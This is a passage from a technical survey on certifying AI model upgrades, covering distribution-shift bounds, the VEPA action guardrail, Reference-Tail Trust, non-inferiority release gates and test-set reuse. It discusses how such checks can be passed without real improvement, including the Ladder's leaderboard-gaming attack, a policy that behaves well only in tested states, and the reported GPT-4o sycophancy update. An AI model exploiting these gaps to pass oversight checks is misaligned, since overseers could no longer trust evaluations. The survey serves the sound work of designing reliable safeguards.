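Let $g(x) = m(x,K') - m(x,K)$ be the candidate's gain on case $x$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{D'}[g] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{D}[g] - 2\,\mathrm{TV}(D,D').$$

Turning $D$ into $D'$ means moving probability $\mathrm{TV}$ from some cases to others. At worst, every case that loses probability has $g = 1$ and every case that gains it has $g = -1$, so each unit of probability moved lowers the mean of $g$ by 2. A single policy's score lies between 0 and 1, so its mean falls by at most $\mathrm{TV}$.

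A shift of 0.015 can therefore erase a certified gain of 0.03. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely chores, and the candidate finishes 30 that the incumbent cannot and fails none that the incumbent can do. The family then moves, and 15 of those 30 chores are replaced by 15 that only the incumbent can do. The candidate now has 15 gains and 15 losses, for a net gain of zero, although 98.5% of the chores are unchanged.

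In these formulas, a case includes everything that affects its score. If $D$ describes only what the robot sees, there is another source of loss, because a new refrigerator may look the same but open from the other side. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives a bound for learned classifiers with a separate term for such changes. The error on the new distribution is at most the sum of the best achievable error on the old one, a term for the finite sample, the average change in the correct labels, and the total variation distance. When the comparison is with the best classifier for the new distribution, the last two terms double.

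In practice, it is hard to show that the shift is below 0.015. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, point out that a divergence computed without the correct answers is never larger than the full divergence, so a small measured shift does not prove that the true shift is small. To find out how their own method would perform on data from a later year, they tested it on that data. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) uses a stricter policy, in which the old certificate lapses and a new certification stage starts after any change of task, prompt or verifier.

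### Impossibility results for learning across distributions

A learner might hope to avoid assuming a small shift by collecting observations from the new conditions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied how far this can go when the observations come without correct answers. Their learner receives labeled examples from a source distribution and unlabeled examples from a target distribution. It outputs a classifier that answers 0 or 1, and its success depends on the target alone. They considered three assumptions:

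- The same input has the same correct answer, or the same probability of each answer, in both distributions. This is the "covariate shift" assumption.
- The two distributions of inputs are close, as measured on the sets of inputs where two classifiers from a chosen class can disagree.
- Some single classifier in that class has low error on both distributions.

Covariate shift does not guarantee success when combined with only closeness or only a shared good classifier. For every $\epsilon > 0$, there are source and target distributions that satisfy covariate shift and keep the other assumed quantity (the distance between the distributions or the shared classifier's error) below $\epsilon$, but for any learner and any sample size, some labeling of the target gives an error of at least one half with probability at least one half. A 2006 result shows that closeness and a shared good classifier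 are sufficient together, even without covariate shift.

Both theorems assume that the learner sees no labeled example from the target. The theorem for close distributions also requires a class of classifiers whose VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, is small relative to the number of possible inputs. The theorem for a shared good classifier also requires a class with a nested structure, such as thresholds on a line.

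The proof for close distributions uses points spaced evenly along a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all with the answer 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. The points interleave so finely that the distributions are nearly indistinguishable by thresholds, but they share no points. The even points could all have the answer 0 or all have the answer 1, and either would fit everything the learner has seen. Any classifier's error rates on the target under these two labelings add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time under one of them.

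An acceptance rule has the same problem. Suppose the incumbent answers 0 everywhere, and the candidate answers 0 on odd points and 1 on even points. They tie on any bank of odd points. On even points, one is always right and the other always wrong, but the bank doesn't show which is which. One labeled even point would settle this example. Unlike $\tilde K$'s case, where two policies share one test record, here the same record is consistent with two possible sets of correct answers on the even points.

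Giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones is a popular remedy, but it can increase the error. Ben-David and colleagues describe two problems that look almost alike by the measures above. Reweighting lowers the target error from 1 to nearly 0 in one problem and raises it from 0 to nearly 1 in the other.

Later work found further limits. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case in which a network learns features that look the same in both domains and has low source error, but still fails on the target. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of those examples can be unlabeled target examples, which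 are often easy to collect.

These are all worst-case results. Ben-David and colleagues say that adaptation works in practice for animals, people, and machines. Their theorems rule out a guarantee under the stated assumptions, but a particular transfer may still succeed.

### VEPA: checking rules against every possible event

A proof can cover untested inputs if a program can search or reason about the whole set of inputs. Suppose the robot's rules read only 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the bottle has its cap on. That gives $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible inputs, and a program can confirm that none with a capped bottle leads to the action "pour". The check doesn't use test cases, so a policy like $\tilde K$ could not pass it just by acting correctly in the states a test visits.

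*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to guardrails, programs that allow or refuse an AI agent's actions before they take effect. It describes each action as an event with fields for the actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool, and each field takes its value from a fixed list. A rule is a set of conditions on these fields and a decision to allow or refuse. When feedback reveals mistakes, a language model proposes changes to the rules, and a deterministic verifier rejects any rule set that contains a conflict. Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and some possible event satisfies the conditions of both.

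Suppose one rule forbids sending confidential data to external recipients, and another allows managers to use email. They conflict because a manager could email confidential data to an external recipient. The verifier finds this event even if no manager has tried it, and returns it to the language model as a counterexample. If the model restricts the second rule to internal recipients, the conflict disappears for every event, since no recipient is both internal and external.

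The verifier can check for conflicts between rules without listing every event. Each rule permits a set of values for each entry, and two rules can apply to the same event only if their permitted sets overlap on every entry. Eight entries with ten values each give 100 million possible events, but eight comparisons are enough to tell whether two rules overlap. The verifier checks every pair of rules with opposite decisions. Since every accepted set of rules passes this check, and leaving some rules inactive cannot create a conflict, the rules in use never conflict. Like Kintsugi's type-preservation result, this holds whatever the language model proposes.

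Freedom from conflict is a narrow property, however, since even a guardrail whose only rule is "allow everything" has it. VEPA relies on past cases to judge whether its rules are right, which is an empirical matter. When it searches for better rules, it weighs newly fixed mistakes against newly broken decisions, so it can accept a change that breaks some correct decisions. Nguyen and colleagues looked at examples that every method in their comparison had decided correctly before adapting. VEPA's later updates turned 3.8% of these into mistakes, compared with 6.6% to 12.7% for the other methods. This is a good result, but it was measured on particular examples, and there is no proof that it holds for others.

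With the default settings, before a new rule takes effect, it also needs 13 past cases in its favor and none against, or about 32 in favor and one against. At that point the median estimate of its error rate is below 5%. The median is a weak standard, because after 13 supporting cases the statistical model still implies a probability of about 49% that the true error rate is above 5%. It would take 58 supporting cases to lower that probability to 5%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the median to let the rules grow quickly, and that some of the supporting cases may be the ones that prompted the rule.

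Errors can also enter before any rule applies. A language model reads the agent's activity and fills in the event's fields. If it records an external recipient as internal, the rules will be applied correctly to an inaccurate event. When the model cannot determine a value, it enters "unknown", and a condition such as "recipient is not external" then counts as true unless the rule also excludes "unknown". Because its lists are fixed, VEPA also cannot write a rule about a risk that none of its fields can express.

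The verifier still seems worth having. Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy with an averaged F1 score that gives equal weight to allowing and refusing. On a mixture of three benchmarks, removing the verifier lowered the final score by 0.13, while removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.03.

### Reference-Tail Trust: a limit on each answer

VEPA checks its rules before they are applied to any event. Reference-Tail Trust (RTT), by Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, instead checks each batch of answers at the time of use, so nobody has to foresee the inputs. RTT applies to neural networks that classify items, mainly items linked in a graph. The incumbent network stays frozen, and a learned update proposes changes to the network's internal values while the network processes a batch, or "call".

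For every item $i$ and every class $c$, RTT guarantees

$$p^{\text{served}}_{ic} \;\geq\; e^{-H}\, p^{\text{incumbent}}_{ic},$$

where $H$ is a budget set in advance. In the main experiment $H = 1$, so each class keeps at least 37% of the probability that the incumbent gave it. The usual training loss for a classifier is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Because the floor applies to every class, the loss on an item can rise by at most $H$ whichever class is correct, and RTT needs no labels to enforce it. A separate budget limits the average worst-case rise over a call to 0.05. If all items count equally, at most 5% of them can use their full allowance of 1.

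To enforce the budgets, a checker calculates the most each internal change could move the final answers after passing through the incumbent's remaining layers. It adds up these maximum effects, with an allowance for rounding errors. If it cannot confirm that the total is within budget, the system returns the incumbent's answers for the whole call. The guarantee therefore holds for any proposed update, including a malicious one, provided the checker is correct.

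Even with this floor, the decision can change. If the incumbent gives the correct class a probability of 0.90, the served answer may give it 0.33 and a wrong class 0.67. If the incumbent gives the correct class only 0.01, the floor protects almost nothing. The simpler method of mixing in the incumbent's answer can achieve the same floor, because a prediction satisfies it exactly when it is a mixture with at least 37% weight on that answer. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez acknowledge this and justify RTT by its accuracy and running time. RTT takes 1.42 times as long as the incumbent alone, compared with 2.18 times for running two networks one after the other and combining their outputs.

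How often the update does harm has to be estimated from a sample of calls. In a test of 2,048 calls, RTT raised the average loss by more than the 0.002 tolerance on 12 calls, while the learned update without RTT's control did so on 159. This gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.95% on the rate of such increases under RTT, for calls drawn in the same way. Lowering the call budget from 0.05 to 0.002 makes such an increase impossible on any call but reduces the average improvement from 0.0065 to 0.0020.

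### Certifying a region of parameters

A proof can also cover updates. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region around a network's current parameters in which every setting keeps performance on an old task above a required level. In the simplest version, the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. Training on a new task can then use any data and any algorithm, as long as a final step moves each parameter back within its limits.

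To certify the box $T$, a program passes intervals through the network in place of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, the product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. At the end the program has a score $\ell(x)$ for each test case $x$ that no setting in the box can fall below. Hoeffding's bound then applies to these worst-case scores. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every $\theta$ in $T$ satisfies

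$$\mu(\theta) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, the radius is 0.039, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires an average worst-case score of about 94%. The formula requires independent cases that were not used to choose the box. Once the box has passed, the bound covers every setting in it, so a later update within the box can depend on the test cases without weakening the guarantee. A policy like $\tilde K$ can be in a box that passed only if the sample of cases was unrepresentative enough for the bound to fail, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

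This protection restricts what the network can learn. In one experiment with handwritten digits, a plain box left the parameters so little room to change that accuracy on the next task was 0.20. Accuracy rose to 0.73 when Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used some data from that task in advance to decide which parameters to leave free.

Interval arithmetic also overstates the possible effects of an update. If a network subtracts a quantity from itself, the true result is 0, but if the quantity lies between 0.9 and 1.1, interval arithmetic gives a range from $-0.2$ to $0.2$. These errors build up with depth and width, and in a deep network they can leave the early layers with almost no freedom to change. In their larger experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoided the problem by updating only a final layer. For photographs, they froze the rest of an 18-layer network after the first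 task, and for text they trained a single layer on the fixed outputs of large language models. They have not shown that the method gives useful guarantees when every layer of a large model changes.

The certificate applies only to the distribution that supplied the test cases. For example, if the network learned its old task from one hospital's scanner, the box protects its accuracy on scans from that machine. A different scanner would require new cases and a new calculation.

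## A release rule for model upgrades: undetected harm against demonstrated non-inferiority

An evaluator needs access to the network's internals to certify a box of parameters, but often can only run the incumbent and the candidate on a random sample of cases. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, show how to make a single release decision from such a sample while limiting the chance of releasing a harmful candidate. Their method relies on a distinction from drug trials between finding no evidence of harm and finding evidence that any harm is small.

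### Slices, tolerances and paired differences

The robot's average over all chores can rise while its cooking gets worse, so Zhang and colleagues divide the cases into slices. A slice is a group of cases that matters in its own right, such as one language, one class of image or one kind of customer. Each slice $s$ has its own distribution $D_s$, from which the evaluator draws $n_s$ cases. The true change in performance on the slice is

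$$\delta_s = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_s}[\,m(x,K') - m(x,K)\,].$$

Before seeing any test results, the evaluator sets a tolerance $\tau_s \geq 0$, the largest acceptable loss on slice $s$. A candidate is harmful if $\delta_s < -\tau_s$ for at least one slice. The rule should release a harmful candidate with probability at most $\alpha$, here 5%.

The estimate of $\delta_s$ is $\hat\delta_s$, the mean difference in score over the sampled cases. Both policies run on the same cases, so neither can score higher because it was given easier ones. This usually makes the comparison much more precise than running each policy on a separate sample.

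For pass-or-fail scores, the variance of a paired difference is roughly the share of cases on which exactly one policy succeeds. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that this variance depends on how often the two models disagree, not on how hard the benchmark is. Suppose each policy succeeds on 90% of cases and the two disagree on 4%. The variance per case is about 0.04 with pairing, but $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$ with separate samples, so separate samples would need 4.5 times as many cases for the same precision.

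Language models add another source of noise because they can answer the same question differently on each attempt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates both effects with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half the problems, a difference has to reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant without pairing, and 8 points with pairing. If the evaluator also averages many answers per problem, 2 to 4 points are typically enough. Averaging does not reduce the noise that comes from which questions are in the sample. In a worked example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a second answer per question cuts the variance by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

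### Three rules for the same evidence

Let $\sigma$ be the standard error of $\hat\delta$, which measures the typical size of its sampling error, and let $z = 1.645$, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. For a single slice, Zhang and colleagues compare three conditions for release:

- Point estimate: $\hat\delta \geq -\tau$
- No detected harm: $\hat\delta + z\sigma \geq -\tau$
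- Non-inferiority: $\hat\delta - z\sigma \geq -\tau$

Kintsugi's check on its protected bank is the point-estimate rule with a tolerance of zero, and it does not account for $\sigma$. The no-detected-harm rule blocks a candidate only when even an optimistic reading of the data puts the loss beyond the tolerance, whereas the non-inferiority rule releases a candidate only when a pessimistic reading puts the loss within it.

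Zhang and colleagues consider a candidate with a true loss of 0.20, four times the tolerance of 0.05. If the sampling error is normal, the chance of releasing this candidate depends on $\sigma$ as follows.

| Standard error | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 9% | Under 0.001% |
| 0.10 | 7% | 56% | 0.08% |
| 0.20 | 23% | 81% | 0.8% |
| Very large | 50% | 95% | 5% |

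More noise makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass because it raises $\hat\delta + z\sigma$, so testing on fewer cases makes the rule more lenient. Under the non-inferiority rule, noise also makes a high estimate by chance more likely, but the required estimate rises with $\sigma$, which keeps the chance of releasing a harmful candidate at or below 5%.

Some researchers confuse the two rules. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* reviewed 16 articles on whether remote care was no worse than ordinary care. Nine tested against a margin, while the other seven tested for a difference and claimed non-inferiority when they did not find a significant one. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), warns that failing to reject a hypothesis does not show that it is true, since the sample may have been too small.

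Release gates can also require different standards of evidence for gains and losses. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes such a gate for a small language model that trains on tasks it proposes itself. The candidate must show improvement on an exact paired test at the 5% level. The retention check uses only point estimates, requiring that measured accuracy on each earlier release's held-out suite drop by no more than 0.05. A candidate whose true loss on one suite is slightly over 0.05 would pass the check on that suite nearly half the time.

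Non-inferiority tests can also mislead. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains that a trial that cannot detect real differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the risk of a false claim of non-inferiority. Similarly, if the robot's test bank contained only chores so easy that both policies finished them all, the candidate would pass given enough chores, whatever its faults on harder ones.

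A check for detected harm can still be useful as an addition to a non-inferiority test. The extra condition can block a good change, but it cannot make a false release more likely. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses both kinds of test when it tries out product changes on some of its users. Spotify releases a change only if at least one target measure has improved significantly, every "guardrail" measure has passed a non-inferiority test, no measure has deteriorated significantly, and tests of the experiment's own validity find no problem.

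### Why the number of slices needs no correction

To apply the non-inferiority rule to many slices, Zhang and colleagues calculate a p-value $p_s$ for each one. A small $p_s$ means that a result at least this favorable would be unlikely if the slice's true loss were at or beyond the tolerance. The p-value is valid if, whenever the true loss is that large, the probability that $p_s \leq t$ is at most $t$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1. The gate releases the candidate only if $p_s \leq \alpha$ for every slice, and otherwise keeps the incumbent.

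Their theorem states that this gate releases a harmful candidate with probability at most $\alpha$, however many slices there are. The proof has four steps.

1. Fix the candidate. The evaluator may have chosen it with the help of other data, but not with the cases used in this test.
2. If the candidate is harmful, there is at least one slice on which its loss exceeds the tolerance. Pick one and call it $s^*$.
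3. The gate can release the candidate only if every slice passes, so $s^*$ has to pass. Because $p_{s^*}$ is valid, this happens with probability at most $\alpha$.
4. If the candidate is not harmful, releasing it is not an error. Keeping the incumbent is never an error either, because its difference from itself is exactly zero.

Adding slices doesn't weaken the argument, because a harmful candidate must still pass on $s^*$ as well as on the added slices. The slices can depend on one another in any way, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the cases within each slice are independent.

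A correction is necessary when success on any one measure is enough. In an example from the FDA's guidance, a drug with no effect is tested on ten independent measures, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success, and the chance of at least one false success is about 22%. For Spotify's rule, Schultzberg and colleagues divide $\alpha$ by the number of target measures, because one improvement is enough, but test each guardrail at the full $\alpha$, because every guardrail must pass.

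The theorem covers only losses beyond the tolerance and does not guarantee any improvement. A candidate that loses 0.01 on every slice can pass if the tolerance is 0.03. An evaluator who also wants the overall average to rise can add a required test for that, again without a correction.

### What 20,000 simulated decisions show

Zhang and colleagues simulated these decisions with 512 cases per slice and a tolerance of 0.02. The candidate scored either 0.2 higher or 0.2 lower than the incumbent on each case. The harmful candidate had a true loss of 0.022 on one slice, just beyond the tolerance, and a gain of 0.08 on every other slice. The safe candidate had a gain of 0.01 on every slice. They used exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation for the non-inferiority rule. Each figure is the share of 20,000 trials in which the rule released the candidate.

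| Candidate and rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Harmful, no detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Harmful, exact non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Safe, exact non-inferiority | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |

The no-detected-harm rule gets worse with more slices because it uses a stricter significance threshold to avoid false alarms. With 32 slices, each alarm must be significant at $0.05/32$, or about 0.16%, and real harm seldom produces such strong evidence.

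A loss of 0.022 barely exceeds the tolerance of 0.02, and few users would notice the excess. But the no-detected-harm rule would often miss larger losses too. With the same 32 slices and 512 cases, a candidate with a true loss of about 0.046 on one slice, more than twice the tolerance, would still pass about half the time.

The last row shows that the non-inferiority rule can reject good candidates. In about three quarters of trials with 32 slices, it rejected a candidate that was better on every slice, because one unlucky slice is enough to block a release. With 2,048 cases per slice, it accepted this candidate every time. Dependence between slices also raised the acceptance rate. When all 32 slices shared the same underlying randomness, they tended to pass or fail together, so the candidate passed 96% of the time with 512 cases.

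Drug trials and product tests face the same loss of power, where power is the chance of accepting a candidate that deserves it. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that if each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass less than 11% of the time. They propose planning each test with enough data to raise its own chance of passing. In its guidance, the FDA rejects the easier remedy of loosening the error limit on each test.

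The 5% limit applies to the chance that the procedure releases a given harmful candidate, not to the share of released candidates that are harmful. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidates on 32 slices each, and 900 of the candidates resemble the simulated harmful one while 100 resemble the safe one. The gate would release about 23 harmful candidates and 24 safe ones, so almost half of all releases would be harmful.

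### Testing many candidates on one sample

The theorem covers one candidate chosen without using the test cases. Developers often have many candidates, such as several training runs or blends of the old and new weights. If they test all of them on one sample and release any that passes, each harmful candidate is another chance to release a harmful model by mistake.

In a second simulation, every candidate had a true loss of 0.0205 against the same tolerance of 0.02, with 2,048 cases. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 such candidates at 5% each, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. They describe three ways to prevent this:

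- Test each of $J$ candidates at level $\alpha/J$. The chances of error then add up to at most $\alpha$. With 100 candidates, this reduced harmful releases to 3.0% of trials.
- Fix an order in advance, test each candidate at the full $\alpha$, and stop at the first failure. To release any harmful candidate, the gate first has to pass the earliest harmful one in the order, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$.
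- Use separate development data to choose one candidate, and test only that one.

The first two apply *Learn then Test* (2021), a general framework for choosing among versions of a model with a guaranteed limit on error. In Hoeffding's bound, the number of cases grows with $\ln(J/\alpha)$, so dividing $\alpha$ by 100 to test 100 candidates requires only about two and a half times as many cases as testing one, for the same radius. Testing in a fixed order avoids this increase, but a bad candidate early in the order can end the search before it reaches a good one.

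Even when the full upgrade is unacceptable, a developer can gain by searching for an acceptable blend of the old and new weights. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example with eight slices in which the full upgrade raises the average by 0.115 but loses 0.06 on one slice. With 2,048 cases per slice, blending all the weights in a single proportion and then certifying the result kept 11% of the average gain. Blending two blocks of weights in separate proportions kept 42%. They designed the example to favor two-block blending, which did not do better in their experiment with real networks.

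### Ten runs with handwritten digits and no upgrade

That experiment used 1,797 images of handwritten digits. Each digit was a slice, with a tolerance of 0.03. In each of five runs, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network as the incumbent, then trained it further on only the digits 0 to 4. Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0% because the network forgot the other digits. They used development images to choose a blend of the old and new weights, and the chosen blends were about as accurate as the incumbent. In five more runs, they continued training on all ten digits, which raised accuracy to 95.9% for the new network and about 95.5% for the blends. The gate rejected the chosen blend in all ten runs and kept the incumbent.

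No candidate could have passed. The certification sample had only 35 to 37 images of each digit, and the gate used Hoeffding's bound. For a paired difference and 36 cases, the radius is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/0.05)}{36}} \approx 0.41.$$

To pass with a tolerance of 0.03, a candidate had to gain about 38 percentage points on every digit. When the incumbent recognizes over 90% of a digit's images, even a perfect candidate can gain fewer than ten points. The runs confirm that the fallback works, but the rejections are not evidence about the quality of the blends.

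Reducing the radius to 0.03 would take about 6,660 images of each digit, and even that would not be enough in practice. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would then have to match or beat it in the sample on all ten digits, and it would manage this on any one digit only about half the time. Zhang and colleagues derive a sufficient number of cases for a candidate to pass on all $S$ slices with probability at least $1-\beta$:

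$$n_s \geq \frac{2}{(\delta_s+\tau_s)^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)} + \sqrt{\ln(S/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

For ten digits, no true change and an 80% chance of passing, this gives about 30,600 images per digit, or more than 300,000 in total.

Much of this sample size comes from the choice of bound. Hoeffding's interval in effect assumes the largest variance that the range of scores allows, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes. If two policies disagree on 5% of cases, the actual variance of their difference is about one twentieth of that maximum. The empirical Bernstein bound adapts to this smaller variance and would reach a radius of 0.03 with about 1,300 cases. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops intervals that can be tighter still and remain valid for any sample size. A normal approximation would be unreliable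 at the 150 cases it calls for, because the two policies would differ on only seven or eight of them.

Successive versions of a language model can disagree far more often than this. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared five pairs of versions on 3,000 MMLU-Pro benchmark questions. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 365 answers went from right to wrong while overall accuracy rose by 2.1 points, so exactly one version was right on about 26% of the questions. With that much disagreement, a tolerance of 0.03 and no true change, a single slice needs about 1,800 cases for an 80% chance of passing, even under the normal approximation. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown that anyone can certify language-model upgrades with a realistic evaluation budget.

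### Losses the slice averages miss

The guarantee covers the average on each slice, not individual predictions, so gains on some items can still offset losses on others, as they could in Kintsugi's protected bank. In all five version updates on MMLU-Pro, between 25% and 29% of the old version's correct answers became wrong, including in an update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 that raised accuracy by 14 points.

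The guarantee also does not cover slices that nobody defined. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. Evaluations before release generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release. Adding cases to the existing evaluations would have measured other behaviors more precisely without measuring sycophancy.

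A similar gap affected Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added an instruction to keep responses short after several weeks of testing found no regressions "in the set of evaluations we ran". The company later ran a broader set, saw a 3% drop on one evaluation, and removed the instruction.

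The guarantee is also weaker when test cases are related to each other. In the digits data, for example, one person may have written several of the images. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. An evaluator who treated them as independent would release harmful candidates more often than the stated 5%.

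The guarantee does not extend to future conditions either, and the 5% limit applies to one release attempt. Over a series of releases, the chances of error add up, and losses that are each within the tolerance can add up too.

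## The Two-Gate rule: reusing one validation set for many updates

A self-modifying system often checks its updates on a single validation set. The first check can be a fair test, but the second proposal depends on whether the first one passed, so the cases are no longer fresh to it. Statistical Gödel Machines avoid this problem by drawing new cases for every decision, which uses a lot of data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) instead propose the Two-Gate rule in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. The rule allows any number of updates on one validation set, provided that the system stays within a family of predictors chosen before the first test.

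### How a test set leaks

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how someone who knows nothing about a task can score above chance on it. Suppose a competition hides 4,000 yes-or-no labels and reports the accuracy of any list of guesses. The attacker submits many random lists, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote of the kept lists on each item. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. After 1,000 random lists, the majority-vote list should score about 61%, although its true accuracy is 50%. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The majority-vote list did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

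The attacker only needs to know whether each list scored at least 50%, so announcing passes and failures instead of scores is not enough to make a test set safe to reuse.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, bound the error from reuse by counting possible histories of decisions. If a proposer sees only yes-or-no decisions, $k$ decisions have at most $2^k$ possible histories, so there are fewer than $2^k$ candidates it could submit. The evaluator can divide $\alpha$ by the number of these candidates, as if testing them all at once. With 10,000 cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, the radius of Hoeffding's bound is 0.012 for one candidate fixed in advance and 0.019 for 100 of them. For 100 candidates that each depend on the earlier decisions, it is 0.060. If at most five of the 100 can pass, far fewer histories are possible, and the radius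 falls to 0.035.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues' main method, Thresholdout, limits what an analyst learns from a holdout set. It compares a predictor's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that; otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout average with random noise added. For $n$ independent holdout cases, the number of questions Thresholdout can answer reliably grows exponentially with $n$, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits is at most quadratic in $n$.

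The Ladder is a simpler rule for competitions. It reports a new score only if the submission's error is below the best reported so far by a margin $\eta$, and otherwise repeats the old score. Since error lies between 0 and 1, there can be only about $1/\eta$ new scores however many submissions arrive, which keeps the number of histories small. With a suitable margin, the best reported error after $k$ submissions is, with high probability, within order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the lowest true error among them. If the organizer reports every score, the gap can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

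The Ladder held up well against a version of the attack adapted to it. Each random list that sets a record makes the next record harder to set, so only about $\log k$ lists succeed. The Ladder's ranking of 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality competition was close to the ordinary one. The rule is weaker if one participant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that with $M$ accounts, about $M/\varepsilon^3$ cases are enough to keep the error within $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

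An acceptance rule works much like the Ladder if it requires a clear margin and reveals only whether each update was accepted. Kintsugi's gate does not meet these conditions, because it requires no fixed margin and its editing model reads traces of failed games.

### What later studies of test-set reuse found

In practice, people have reused test sets heavily with surprisingly little harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Participants saw their scores on a public part of the test set, while a private part determined the winners. If participants had overfitted badly, public scores would have kept rising while private ones stalled, but this rarely happened. Among the best submissions, overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy.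 The exceptions included a competition with only 90 public test cases and one whose roughly 4,000 cases came from seven people.

Image benchmarks show a similar pattern. When researchers rebuilt the test sets, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this to distribution shift. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones. This may be partly because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that overfitting is harder when there are many possible answers. Results for automated search are more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found some overtuning in about 40% of runs, meaning that the search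 picked settings that looked better in validation but generalized worse.

These results are reassuring for people who submit models to large test sets, but they apply less well to an automatic editor that reads every failure on a bank of 134 games and keeps editing until none remain. In the four most popular accuracy competitions that Roelofs and colleagues studied, the smallest public test set had 3,171 cases, and participants never saw its labels.

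### Capacity

The Two-Gate rule limits which predictors the proposer can submit. Unlike Thresholdout and the Ladder, it doesn't limit what the proposer can learn from the test set. The limit on predictors is based on the capacity of a family of predictors, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way.

Suppose the kitchen robot calls a jug full if it weighs at least $k$ kilograms, where $k$ can be any number. For a single jug, we can choose $k$ to get either answer, but no $k$ makes a 2-kilogram jug full and a 3-kilogram jug not full. The VC dimension is therefore 1, even though the family has infinitely many rules. On $n$ jugs of different weights, the rules give only $n+1$ different sets of answers, so a moderate sample is enough to check the whole family at once.

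Wang and colleagues use polynomials as an example. If a rule answers yes or no by the sign of a degree-$d$ polynomial in one variable, its answer can change up to $d$ times along the line, and the family of such rules has VC dimension $d+1$. A system that keeps raising the degree can eventually fit any training set, including one with random labels. Changing the training algorithm but not the degree does not enlarge the family.

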